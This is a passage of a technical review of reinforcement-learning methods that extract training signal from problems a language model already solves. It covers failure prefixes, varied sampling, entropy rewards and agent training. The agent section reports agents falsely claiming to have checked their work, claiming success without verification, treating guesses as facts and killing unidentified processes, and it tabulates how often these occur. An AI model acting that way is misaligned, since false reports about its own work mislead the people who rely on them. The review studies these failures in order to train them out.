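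Two rows of the table don't fit a simple account of saturation. The full MATH dataset includes the unsaturated problems, which the model solves a little over half the time on average and which should have provided plenty of mixed groups. If the runs were equally long, the full-MATH run would have included unsaturated problems about 39 percent as often as the medium run did. A proportional gain would have been about 1.3 points, but the model gained only 0.3. Adding unsaturated problems to the failure prefixes also cut the gain from those prefixes by more than half.

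One possible reason is that there are many problems with accuracies near zero, which the mean doesn't show. These problems may be too hard, have wrong reference answers or have answers the checker can't grade reliably. They would produce few useful groups, and some would reward the wrong behavior. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, but they suggest that removing saturated problems from MATH wouldn't have been enough to fix the stall, so it makes sense to inspect the unsaturated problems too.

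### Length limits and a second round

The method allows longer answers overall, because the 8,000-token limit applied only to the continuation. When Kim and colleagues counted the opening toward the limit, the average fell from 44.5 to 44.3. The limit may also have lowered the average of the medium-difficulty run, whose problems need longer answers. With 12,000 tokens, that average rose from 44.0 to 44.4. Under these fairer limits the two kinds of training are nearly equal, so failure prefixes can replace medium-difficulty problems but don't improve on them.

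Openings can become less useful as the model learns to recover from them, so Kim and colleagues ran a second round. They collected new failures from the trained model, chose new openings and continued training. The average rose to 45.0, or 44.8 with the fixed cut. The half-point gain over the first round came entirely from the small AIME 2024 benchmark, which rose by 2.6 points. The combined score on the other four benchmarks fell slightly.

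The January version reported a similar second-round gain, from 43.4 to 44.0. In a control run, another 400 steps with the old openings left the average at 43.4, so extra training alone is less likely to have caused the improvement. However, this gain is also small enough that luck in training could matter.

The January experiment was also smaller, with 1,000 saturated problems from MATH and DeepScaleR and a limit of 6,000 tokens. Training on failure prefixes gave a score of 43.4, compared with 43.2 for medium problems and 40.7 for saturated problems. The advantage also held when Kim and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of up to 32 answers was correct, and the answers stayed about as long as the original model's. The two versions agree on the main comparison, but they come from the same team and use the same model.

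### Better recovery, at a price

Kim and colleagues tested directly whether the model had learned to recover. They took each model's own incorrect and correct answers to MATH500 questions, cut them at different points and sampled 32 continuations. They used only questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 176 in the January version.

In the May version, starting from the first 30 percent of a wrong answer lowered the failure-prefix model's accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. But the failure-prefix model also benefited less from a good start, gaining 12.1 points from the first 30 percent of a correct answer, compared with 20.0 for the untrained model.

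The January results show how the other training sets compare:

| Model | From the question | After 30% of a wrong answer | After 30% of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.1 | 35.5 | 67.5 |
| Saturated problems | 60.9 | 38.7 | 70.2 |
| Medium-difficulty problems | 63.3 | 40.8 | 73.4 |
| Failure prefixes | 65.2 | 53.7 | 70.2 |

The drop for the same untrained model is much larger here than in the May version, so the exact numbers depend on the details of the test. But in both versions, failure-prefix training roughly halved the drop after a bad start and reduced the gain after a good one by about 40 percent.

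The failure-prefix model gained less from a correct opening, even after accounting for its higher starting accuracy. The opening removed 14 percent of its remaining errors, compared with 21 percent for the untrained model and 27 percent for the medium-trained one. The failure-prefix model had apparently become more willing to abandon correct work. Its training examples all started from the beginnings of failed answers, so distrusting earlier steps in general would often have earned it a reward.

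This matters most on saturated problems, where nearly all openings are sound. Suppose a model solves a problem 97 percent of the time. Four percent of its openings are bad and lead to failure half the time, while the other 96 percent lead to failure about 1 percent of the time. Lowering the failure rate after bad openings from 50 to 40 percent would raise accuracy by 0.4 points. But if the failure rate after good openings rose from 1 to 1.5 percent, accuracy would drop by about 0.5 points, leaving the model slightly worse. MATH500 accuracy rose in the experiment, so there was no such loss overall, but a trainer who needs reliability on mastered problems should measure accuracy on them separately.

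The test also doesn't prove that better recovery caused the benchmark gains. The medium-trained model reached almost the same benchmark average with little improvement in recovery. The model could solve the tasks in both training sets about half the time, and that level of difficulty alone might account for much of the gain. Training on equally difficult openings that don't come from the model's own mistakes would help separate the two explanations.

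### What the search costs

The benchmark comparison leaves out the cost of finding and choosing the openings. The rollouts for each stage follow from the published settings:

| Stage | Calculation | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding saturated problems and failures | 7,500 × 128 | 960,000 |
| Choosing the openings | 2,147 × 9 × 32 | 618,336 |
| Training to the best checkpoint | 600 steps × 160, with each batch used twice | 48,000 or 96,000 |

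Each training batch held 160 rollouts, 16 for each of 10 problems. If a "step" means one update, the 600 steps used 300 fresh batches, or 48,000 rollouts. If it means one fresh batch, the steps used 96,000 rollouts. Preparation took about 1.58 million rollouts, 16 to 33 times as many as training.

The ratio is similar in tokens. Preparation took 5.26 billion tokens, and the continuations sampled to choose the openings averaged about 3,140 tokens each. If the training rollouts were equally long, training generated between 0.15 and 0.30 billion tokens. But training also includes updates, and as a rule of thumb, one training pass over a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. By this estimate, with two passes over each batch, preparation took only two to five times as much arithmetic as the training run.

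Kim and colleagues describe changes that would reduce the preparation to 0.75 billion tokens. The staged search for failures would use 0.64 billion. Testing cuts at 20 percent intervals, with eight continuations each, would use the other 0.11 billion, which is 5.8 percent of what the testing originally used. However, four cuts with eight continuations each would be 11 percent of the original rollouts, so the real reduction may be somewhat smaller. Even the reduced preparation would generate 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as the training did. The fixed cut avoids the 0.11 billion tokens of testing but still requires failed answers.

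Much of this overhead depends on how often the trainer uses each opening. The run trained on 3,000 to 6,000 groups, so it used each of the 2,147 openings only 1.4 to 2.8 times on average. The table below shows how the total GRPO factor per million tokens changes as the trainer uses each opening more often. The token count includes the tokens needed to find the failure. As in the earlier example, answers average 1,000 tokens. The table also assumes groups of 16, a fixed cut and an accuracy of 0.5 from the opening.

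| Accuracy on the original problem | Ordinary sampling | Opening used once | Opening used ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 18.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

In the same example, new medium problems that needed no screening gave 7.6. Openings from problems at 0.99 can exceed that if the trainer uses them several times, but openings from problems at 0.999 fall short even after ten uses. This comparison assumes that signal from an opening is as useful as signal from a whole problem, and the failure-rate formula gives reason to doubt that.

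A more conclusive test than this arithmetic would give every method the same total amount of compute for searching, choosing openings, generating training rollouts and updating the model. The compute that goes into preparing failure prefixes could instead be used for larger groups or more steps in the run on saturated problems, and for finding and training on more medium problems in the medium run. Each method would need several runs with different random seeds and a rule for choosing checkpoints without using the final benchmarks.

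A control that used 1.58 million ordinary rollouts on the same saturated problems would be stronger than the one in the paper. At one to seven failures per 128 rollouts, it would produce roughly 12,000 to 86,000 failures. The failure-prefix run produced about 24,000 to 48,000, if half of its continuations failed. So once the comparison includes preparation, the method may not have given the model more failures than ordinary training could have. Training on ordinary failures would also have taught the model to avoid its mistakes, not just recover from them, though mostly through the smaller updates that come from groups with a single failure.

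### Getting wrong openings without a search

A weaker model makes mistakes much more often, so it can supply wrong openings with less sampling. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers to MATH problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with eight attempts per problem, and used their openings to train larger models. It adjusted the length of each opening during training to aim for 75 percent accuracy, using at most half of the wrong answer. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.6 with ordinary GRPO to 42.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 43.0 to 44.9 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

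They also compared different kinds of openings on the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Opening | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.6 |
| Correct answers by the weak model | 36.6 |
| Random tokens | 40.5 |
| The model's own failures from before training | 40.7 |
| Wrong answers by the weak model | 42.2 |

Openings from the model's own failures did hardly better than random tokens, and slightly worse on mathematics alone (47.9 against 48.2). This weakens the case for a compute-intensive search for a model's own mistakes. It doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, since the 4-billion-parameter model started at 70.0 percent on MATH500 and had plenty of ordinary failures to learn from. The poor result with correct openings suggests that starting partway through an answer doesn't help by itself.

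The model's own failures may have helped so little because their openings went stale. Xu and colleagues separately measured how much fixed-length openings of each kind lowered accuracy. Openings from the model's own failures lowered it by 14.9 points on average, but by only 2.2 points late in training. The weak model's openings lowered it by 6.9 points on average and still by 3.9 points at the end. A trainer who reuses openings many times to avoid repeating the search should therefore check that they still cause failures.

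Another option is to save failures that come up during training anyway. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with groups of eight rollouts. When six or seven were correct, they saved a failed one and had the model continue from its opening. When only one or two were correct, they did the same with a successful one. A controller adjusted the length of the openings to keep accuracy near 50 percent. The groups that started from the question stayed in the training data.

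On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached its peak training score 1.92 times as fast (in steps) with this method as with the standard one. The speedup was only 1.13 when the method used just the successful openings for hard problems, so most of the benefit depended on also using failed openings for easier ones. These results also come from single training runs. The method is limited on saturated problems because it discards groups in which every answer is correct. At an accuracy of 0.99, only 8 percent of groups of eight contain a failed answer to reuse.

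Choosing where to cut a failed answer could also take fewer rollouts. *PROS* (Huang and Wan, 2026) reuses promising openings from earlier training rollouts and estimates their accuracies with a statistical model that pools information across openings. Similar estimates might replace the 288 continuations per problem in failure-prefix conditioning.

A trainer can also teach recovery without reinforcement learning. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) samples continuations from the model's own wrong openings and trains the model to imitate the ones that recover. It leaves the opening out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the mistake. Unlike a GRPO update, imitation doesn't penalize failed continuations.

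### Correct openings on problems that are too hard

The reverse method, starting from part of a correct answer, helps with problems that a model almost never solves. Usually every rollout in a group fails on these problems, and a correct opening lets some succeed. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, took short openings from human-written solutions. They looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without openings. On hard problems without openings, accuracy was 15.5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent after ordinary training. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 32.9 to 42.5 percent.

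*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the openings from correct answers that the model itself had produced after extensive sampling. Its method, PrefixRL, was about twice as compute-efficient as the strongest alternative, even when the compute used for that sampling was included. Failure-prefix conditioning still needs a comparison that counts sampling compute in this way.

PrefixRL also has a guarantee that doesn't extend to wrong openings. Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal on the combined set of problems with and without openings is also optimal on the original problems. The proof assumes that the openings come from correct answers that an optimal policy could write, and an optimal policy would never write a failed answer. When a trainer uses failure prefixes alone, the objective also doesn't reward the model for answering well from the question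 alone. Adding some of the original saturated problems would be a sensible safeguard. They give almost no signal while the model keeps solving them, but they would start producing mixed groups if it got worse.

Both correct-opening methods still depend on transfer from problems with openings to the original problems. Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with openings, and accuracy on the original problems also improved, though more slowly when the openings were very long. Qu and colleagues found that transfer depended on the model going back over the opening. When they instructed it to continue without repeating or mentioning the earlier steps, it did better with the opening but worse without it. They attribute this to the review bringing the model back to states it can also reach by itself.

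Recovering from a wrong opening usually requires the same kind of backtracking, which may be why failure prefixes help on other problems. A trainer could test this by repeating Qu and colleagues' change of instructions, this time using wrong openings, and checking whether the benchmark gains shrink. PrefixRL's very long openings are also a reason to prefer the earlier cut when two openings have similar accuracy.

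## Sampling more varied answers, or scoring more than correctness

Failure prefixes produce more mistakes by changing where an answer starts. A trainer can also change how the model samples each token, so that answers started from the question alone vary more and fail more often. Another option is to keep sampling the same way but score correct answers on something besides correctness, such as how uncertain the model was or how clear the reasoning is. Neither approach requires a separate search for failures.

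### Forcing variety in half of each group

Ordinary sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so a model that has mastered a problem mostly writes variations of one solution. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, propose a method called Mixed-CUTS (CUTS is short for Constrained Uniform Top-K Sampling). For each problem, the trainer does the following:

1. Sample eight answers in the ordinary way.
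2. Start eight more answers with five ordinarily sampled tokens each.
3. For every later token in those eight, take the five most probable candidates and drop any with a probability below 0.03.
4. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random, giving each the same chance.
5. Check all 16 answers and calculate GRPO advantages over the combined group.

Suppose the top five candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The first two pass the threshold, so the varied half picks the second 50 percent of the time instead of 6 percent. If only one candidate passes, the model always picks it, and if none passes, all five remain candidates.

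Liang and colleagues use a formula for the variance of the combined group's rewards to explain why this should help:

σ² = ½(σₐ² + σᵦ²) + ¼(μₐ − μᵦ)²

Here μₐ and σₐ² are the mean and variance of the rewards in the ordinary half, and μᵦ and σᵦ² are the same for the varied half. If all eight ordinary answers are correct and two of the eight varied answers are wrong, the means are 1 and 0.75 and the variances are 0 and 0.1875. The combined variance is 0.0938 + 0.0156 = 0.1094. This equals k(G − k)/G² for 14 correct answers out of 16, so the size of the update depends only on the number of wrong answers, whichever half they come from.

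Liang and colleagues also say that contrasting the two halves restores a signal when every answer is correct, but their own formula contradicts this. With 16 correct answers, both halves have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, so the combined variance is also 0. GRPO compares rewards, so it does not distinguish between two very different correct solutions. The paper's proof assumes that different token choices lead to different average rewards, but on an easy problem many choices lead to the same answer.

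The benefit therefore depends on how much the varied sampling lowers accuracy. With ordinary sampling at an accuracy of 0.99, 15 percent of groups of 16 contain both correct and incorrect answers. If accuracy in the varied half of each group falls to 0.97, that share rises to 28 percent. If it falls to 0.90, the share rises to 60 percent.

The threshold also excludes some failures. When the model gives one token a probability above 0.97, no alternative can reach 0.03, so the varied half always picks that token. A mistake that starts with a token of 1 percent probability can appear only in the ordinary half. Mixed-CUTS produces more mistakes where the model has several plausible continuations, and these mistakes may differ from the rare ones that make a saturated problem unreliable.

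A related method, ERPO, changes the sampling temperature for each problem according to its past results. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that this improved average and majority-vote accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more common, including those that Mixed-CUTS excludes.

### A large gain on a partly saturated dataset

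Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on MATH and compared Mixed-CUTS with ordinary GRPO. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and training | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 82.5 | 24.2 | 21.5 | 61.3 | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 86.4 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 68.9 | 48.1 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 90.8 | 46.0 | 41.7 | 76.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 70.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
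| GRPO | 83.6 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 85.1 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 62.7 | 36.0 |

On AIME 2025, Mixed-CUTS beat GRPO by 15.1 points with the 4B model and 5.3 points with the 1.7B model. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so 15.1 points is about four or five problems. Luck in a single training run is still unlikely to explain the 4B model's gain, because the model scored between 35.0 and 41.7 with all eight combinations of threshold and candidate count that Liang and colleagues tried. They ran these tests on AIME 2025 itself, though, and the settings in the table scored highest, so the 15.1-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic. With the 1.7B model, two of the eight combinations did slightly worse than GRPO.

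MATH was only partly saturated, since a dataset of all-correct groups couldn't have produced GRPO's gains. GRPO alone raised the larger model's score by 5.1 points on AIME 2025 and 8.3 on AIME 2024, and the smaller model's by more than 11 points on each. The larger model started at 82.5 percent on MATH, almost the same average as the model Kim and colleagues used, for which 39 percent of the training problems weren't saturated. Mixed-CUTS changes the sampling on unsaturated problems too, and on hard ones the varied half of the samples can include correct answers that ordinary sampling misses. Benchmark scores can't separate this benefit from any benefit on mastered problems.

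One result does support the saturation explanation. When Liang and colleagues trained the 4B model on DAPO-17K, a harder set of problems, Mixed-CUTS's advantage over GRPO on AIME 2025 shrank to 1.9 points (56.0 against 54.1). But GRPO trained on the harder problems also did far better than Mixed-CUTS trained on MATH.

Longer answers are another possible explanation. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Liang and colleagues trained them with it turned off. GRPO's answers leveled off at about 1,200 tokens, while those from Mixed-CUTS grew to more than 1,800. With thinking turned on, the untrained 4B model already scored 42.1 on AIME 2025, close to the 41.7 that Mixed-CUTS reached without it. The varied sampling may have restored a style of reasoning the model already had. That would be useful, but it would be little evidence about whether the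 model learned from rare failures. Logging the share of mixed groups separately for easy and hard problems would help distinguish these explanations.

### Training on tokens the model would rarely have chosen

The varied answers are off-policy because they appear in training at different rates than the model would normally produce them. In the earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.06 appears half the time, about eight times too often. Importance sampling would correct for this by giving that token a weight of 0.06/0.50 = 0.12 and the most likely token a weight of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. Correcting a whole answer means multiplying such ratios over hundreds of tokens, which makes the weights vary enormously. Mixed-CUTS omits this correction and treats the varied answers as if the model had sampled them normally.

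Liang and colleagues argue that the bias stays small because the method uses only the top five candidates, drops improbable ones and clips the update. But clipping doesn't correct how often a token appears in the data. They concede that they have no theory of the long-run effect.

On saturated problems, the bias should make the model less varied. In the group with eight correct ordinary answers and two failures among the eight varied ones, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.38 and each failure −2.65. The advantages add up to +3.02 in the ordinary half and −3.02 in the varied half. As a result, even when the choice between two tokens doesn't affect the result, the update pushes the model toward the one it already chooses more often.

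In the 4B experiment, by contrast, the average uncertainty of the model's token choices rose steadily under Mixed-CUTS and stayed roughly flat under GRPO. Longer answers or other changes in style could have caused the rise. The rise would also be consistent with harder problems contributing more, since the varied half does at least as well as the ordinary half on those problems.

### Rewarding uncertain tokens in correct answers

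The other approach is to add a second score that gives all-correct groups a signal. In all the methods below, this score may favor a writing style or high confidence instead of better reasoning. This is hard to detect from the correctness reward, because the answers can stay correct while the style changes.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, use the model's uncertainty about each token. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged and replaces the zero advantages in unanimous groups:

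- In an all-correct group, token t of answer i gets the advantage α × Hᵢₜ.
- In an all-wrong group, it gets −α × (max Hᵢ − Hᵢₜ), where max Hᵢ is the highest entropy in that answer.

Hᵢₜ is the entropy of the model's probabilities just before it picks the token, and α sets the strength. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. High-entropy tokens often occur where the reasoning could branch, so the method reinforces those choices in correct answers and has little effect on routine text.

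Entropy doesn't show which branch is better. The trainer calculates it before the model picks a token, so either branch would get the same advantage. The resulting pushes toward each branch nearly cancel out when averaged over the model's correct answers, as they do in REINFORCE without a baseline. Dividing by answer length and making several updates per batch disturb this balance, but neither adds information about which reasoning is good.

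Le and colleagues nevertheless found clear improvements over GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 33.9 percent for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on MATH, and from 49.9 to 55.1 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on harder problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts also rose, by 4.6 and 4.0 points respectively, which probably would not have happened if the method had only made the models more confident in their usual answers. But these averages combine the effects of all-correct and all-wrong groups, so they don't show what saturated problems contributed.

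Other researchers have had less success with RL-ZVP. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a GRPO setup for two small Qwen3.5 models, and average scores on language tasks rose by at most 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on unanimous groups, again combining all-correct and all-wrong ones. RL-ZVP averaged 61.3, and the paper's own method, which replaces entropy with a contrastive estimate of whether each token is correct, scored 3.2 points higher.

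A trainer could test whether entropy matters by shuffling the entropy values among the tokens of each answer. If the shuffled version works equally well, the gain comes from the extra updates, not from reinforcing the uncertain choices.

### Repeating the most uncertain part of a correct answer

*EchoRL* (2026) starts from the observation that some correct answers contain better ideas than others. In its example, three answers to a problem about a quartic polynomial expand everything by hand, while a fourth uses a shortcut based on logarithmic derivatives.

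The method splits each correct answer into steps at the line breaks and averages the token entropy within each step. It finds the step with the highest average across the group and keeps the answer containing it, up to the end of that step. The trainer then adds an imitation loss, with a weight of 0.001, that makes this opening more likely. Selecting one answer from the group this way consistently favors solutions that pass through uncertain steps. Such a step may be inventive, or the model may have been confused and reached the correct answer by luck.

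Adding this loss to GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.0. On three benchmarks outside the training domain, it rose from 55.6 to 58.4. The choice of text made a difference:

| Text the model imitates | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 44.5 |
| A low-entropy correct answer | 42.9 |
| A whole high-entropy correct answer | 45.2 |
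| The opening up to the highest-entropy step | 47.0 |

The paper also checked whether the method simply rewarded longer answers. Average length followed the same course as under ordinary GRPO, so length doesn't explain the gain, though other style effects remain possible. Repeating the evaluation three times gave similar averages, but this may not capture random variation in training.

The trainer applies the loss to every problem with at least one correct answer, so the gain may not come from saturated ones. If it does, the loss should help more later in training, when all-correct groups are more common. That happened with GRPO, where using the loss only in the first 200 steps gave 44.6, almost no improvement, while using it only in steps 300 to 500 gave 46.8. But with DAPO, using it only in the first 200 steps produced most of the gain (49.6, compared with 47.9 without the loss and 49.9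 with it throughout).

### Adding virtual rewards

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose a remedy and a diagnostic, the Advantage Collapse Rate. This is the share of groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, which in practice means the share of unanimous groups. Across 245 training runs, the rate over the first 100 steps explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy on MATH-500. However, the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, and larger models tended to have both fewer unanimous groups and higher scores. The correlation may therefore reflect the choice of model and data more than the harm that unanimous groups cause. The rate also counts all-correct and all-wrong groups together.

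The remedy, AVSPO, takes a group whose answers all received the same reward and adds virtual rewards, which correspond to no actual text, before calculating the mean and standard deviation. For a group of G answers and a collapse rate ACR, it adds K = G × √ACR virtual rewards, rounded up. If all the answers are correct, it spaces the virtual rewards evenly between 0 and 1.

For a group of eight correct answers and a collapse rate of 0.5, K is 6 and the virtual rewards are 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7. The mean falls from 1 to 0.79 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.29, so every correct answer gets an advantage of +0.73. In an ordinary group of eight with one real failure, each correct answer gets +0.38. AVSPO therefore reinforces correct answers about twice as strongly in an all-correct group as in a group with one failure. Because all eight answers get the same advantage, the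 update can't favor one style of correct answer over another and, like AERO's for all-correct groups, is mostly noise. It can still make the model more likely to repeat whatever answers it happened to sample.

He and colleagues isolated the effect of all-correct groups, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and five random seeds:

| Groups given virtual rewards | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 58.6 ± 1.4 |
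| All-correct only | 60.8 ± 1.5 |
| All-wrong only | 63.2 ± 1.3 |
| Both | 67.2 ± 1.2 |

The gain from all-correct groups alone was 2.2 points, about a quarter of the full method's gain, and the error ranges overlap. Even so, this result is more direct evidence about saturated problems than an overall comparison with GRPO. He and colleagues also report that the full method lowered the collapse rate from 0.40 to 0.15. If they measured this after adding the virtual rewards, the drop is largely automatic, because adding varied numbers to a group gives it variance.

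For five of the six models tested, AVSPO beat GRPO on GSM8K but scored below the untrained model. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 percent before training, 49.8 after GRPO and 59.3 after AVSPO. Some of AVSPO's advantage may come from limiting damage that the training setup caused. Judging reliability on easy problems therefore requires comparing AVSPO with the untrained model as well as with GRPO.

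### Ranking correct answers by quality

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, ask whether a model can learn from differences in quality among its correct answers. They kept problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered correctly in all eight attempts, then ranked the eight answers in one of two ways. In self-judging, the model compared the answers in pairs, and each answer's score was its share of wins. The other method ranked answers by average token entropy, placing the answer the model wrote with the least uncertainty first.

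They trained on fixed sets of these answers with two methods instead of using reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the top-ranked answer more likely relative to the bottom-ranked one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. σ-RRHF trains the model to imitate the top answer and penalizes it for giving a lower-ranked answer a higher probability per token than a higher-ranked one. The training problems were either long sums of additions and subtractions or problems from GSM8K. The scores below are accuracies on separate test problems of the same type.

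| Training | Ranking | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.63 | 67.83 |
| Imitating correct answers | – | 19.38 | 68.10 |
| DPO | Low entropy | 16.28 | 71.17 |
| DPO | Self-judging | 13.97 | 69.34 |
| σ-RRHF | Low entropy | 29.25 | 70.50 |
| σ-RRHF | Self-judging | 21.16 | 55.43 |

The best result on sums was 18.6 points above the starting model. Imitating correct answers without ranking produced 8.8 of those points, so ranking accounts for about half the gain. Training on easier sums, with three to six terms and digits, still raised accuracy on the harder test sums to 22.35 percent.

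These sums may not have been saturated in the stricter sense. The model's accuracy ranged from 7 to 56 percent across the difficulty classes of the main training pool. A problem that the model solves 56 percent of the time still has a 1 percent chance of being solved eight times out of eight, so some problems probably passed the screen by luck. Hiss and colleagues also got better results from harder sums. When they trained on sums that the model solved at most a quarter of the time, simply imitating its correct answers gave 30.19 percent, more than the best method achieved on the saturated sums.

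On GSM8K, self-judging combined with σ-RRHF left the model 12.4 points below its starting accuracy. To find out why, Hiss and colleagues compared the rankings with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-30B. The self-judged rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with Qwen3-30B's, so the model tended to rank answers higher when Qwen3-30B ranked them lower. The low-entropy rankings had a correlation of +0.56 with Qwen3-30B's. Training the model with DPO on Qwen3-30B's rankings gave it an accuracy of 75.52 percent, its best result on GSM8K.

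They also replaced the scores with random numbers. DPO then reached 67.74 percent, about the same as no training, so its gains depended on the ranking. σ-RRHF with random scores fell to 64.57 percent, so the method did some harm by itself and the self-judge's preferences made that harm much worse. These controls show that a ranking contains useful information, but not whether that information is about reasoning. A base model can gain a lot from learning to write clear, orderly solutions, and both the stronger judge and the entropy score may reward such writing.

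The low-entropy result also seems to conflict with *EchoRL*, where imitating low-entropy answers hurt and high-entropy openings helped. The models, tasks and training methods differ, so both results can be right. Low entropy may indicate a sound solution if a base model writes erratically, but only a habitual one if the model is already consistent.

An experiment with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which had already learned to answer in an orderly way, supports this explanation. The model started at 84.32 percent on GSM8K. DPO with low-entropy rankings lowered its accuracy to 82.13 percent, and the stronger judge's rankings left it almost unchanged at 84.44. The best result, 84.95, came from pairs of correct and incorrect answers to harder questions.

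## Training agents from the steps where rare mistakes occur

Pass-or-fail rewards also hide mistakes in long tasks. An agent is a language model that acts by running commands or clicking on a screen. It may take dozens of steps to repair a program or sort files, but the test checks only the end result. If the agent falsely reports that it checked its work, and the work happens to be right, the run passes and training reinforces the false report along with the rest of the run.

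Suppose a bad habit appears in 2 percent of an agent's runs and lowers the pass rate from 70 to 60 percent. Only 28 percent of 16-run groups will contain the habit. A run with the habit still passes 60 percent of the time, and when it does, the update usually makes the habit more likely. Over many groups, the average update makes the habit less likely, but it is small and noisy.

Most of the tasks below are not saturated, but they resemble saturated problems in that runs from the beginning seldom reach a particular mistake. A trainer can instead start runs partway through, as with failure prefixes in mathematics, but an agent's starting point includes the state of a computer as well as text.

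### Finding mistakes that recur across tasks

Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to work at a command line. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model twice in each of 2,017 practice environments. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, examines every step without knowing how the run ends and flags those that make failure more likely.
2. Have the larger model replace each flagged step with a better one, so that the run can continue and reveal later mistakes.
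3. Have a third model sort the wrong steps into types, and keep each type that covers at least 1 percent of them.
4. Choose 80 wrong steps of each type and rebuild the computer's state just before each one.
5. Start groups of 16 runs there. Reward a run only if it passes the tests and a judge model finds that it avoided the mistake in its first five steps.

The search found 12,746 wrong steps, and eight types covered 52.1 percent of them:

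| Type of mistake | Share of wrong steps | Share of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | 15.4% | 46.7% |
| Repeats unnecessary checks | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Produces no runnable command | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Kills processes without identifying them | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Treats guesses as facts | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Claims success without verification | 1.7% | 8.9% |
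| Prints a binary file as text | 1.4% | 6.9% |

Most of the remaining mistakes depended on a detail of one environment, such as the format of a log file, so correcting them would help little with other tasks.

Some of these mistakes are common. False claims about tests appeared in 942 environments, so they occurred in at least 23 percent of the roughly 4,000 runs. Printing a binary file as text occurred in only about 4 percent. For the common types, starting partway helps mainly by letting the trainer skip the earlier steps and tie the reward to one decision.

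The list also depends on the larger model's judgment. Tian and colleagues chose that model partly for its score of 73.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well a model solves tasks rather than how well it spots mistakes. They told the model not to penalize slow steps, yet the second most common type of mistake on the list is running a check whose answer the agent already had.

### Rebuilding the computer's state

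Tian and colleagues had saved the text of each run but not the state of the computer. To restore that state, they reran the earlier commands in a fresh container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) and kept the starting point only if every command reproduced its original output exactly. Of the 640 starting points, 219 passed this check, from 189 environments. Many of the others involved commands whose output depended on the time, random numbers or the network.

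This check probably discards late mistakes more often than early ones. If each command repeats its output 95 percent of the time, a history of ten commands has a 60 percent chance of passing, and a history of thirty has a 21 percent chance. The states can also differ even when the outputs match, because a command can change a file without printing anything.

Rerunning commands can also do harm. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on crashes during agent training, warns that repeating an action may duplicate its lasting effects. It divides an agent's environment into files, running programs and external systems. A fresh container resets the files and programs, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent to an outside service.

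A trainer can avoid rerunning commands by saving the state as the agent works. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of the whole disk after every turn, storing only the changes. It forbids background processes, so it doesn't need to save the computer's memory. When both initial attempts at a task fail, the model reviews the test results, chooses earlier states to continue from and writes a new first step for each continuation.

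Qwen3.8-27B scored an average of 13.9 points higher on three coding benchmarks when trained this way than with ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 39.5 percent less time. Part of the score difference comes from the weak baseline, since GRPO left the model worse than before training on two of the three benchmarks. The average gain over the model before training was 13.2 points.

Agents that use graphical interfaces benefit too. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) restored saved states in about three seconds, while repeating ten steps took 11 to 16 seconds. Repeating the steps could also lead to a different state if a screen loaded at a different speed. Keeping programs running in every copy uses memory, about 0.5 gigabytes per copy in *BunshinRL* (2026).

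### Fewer repeated mistakes

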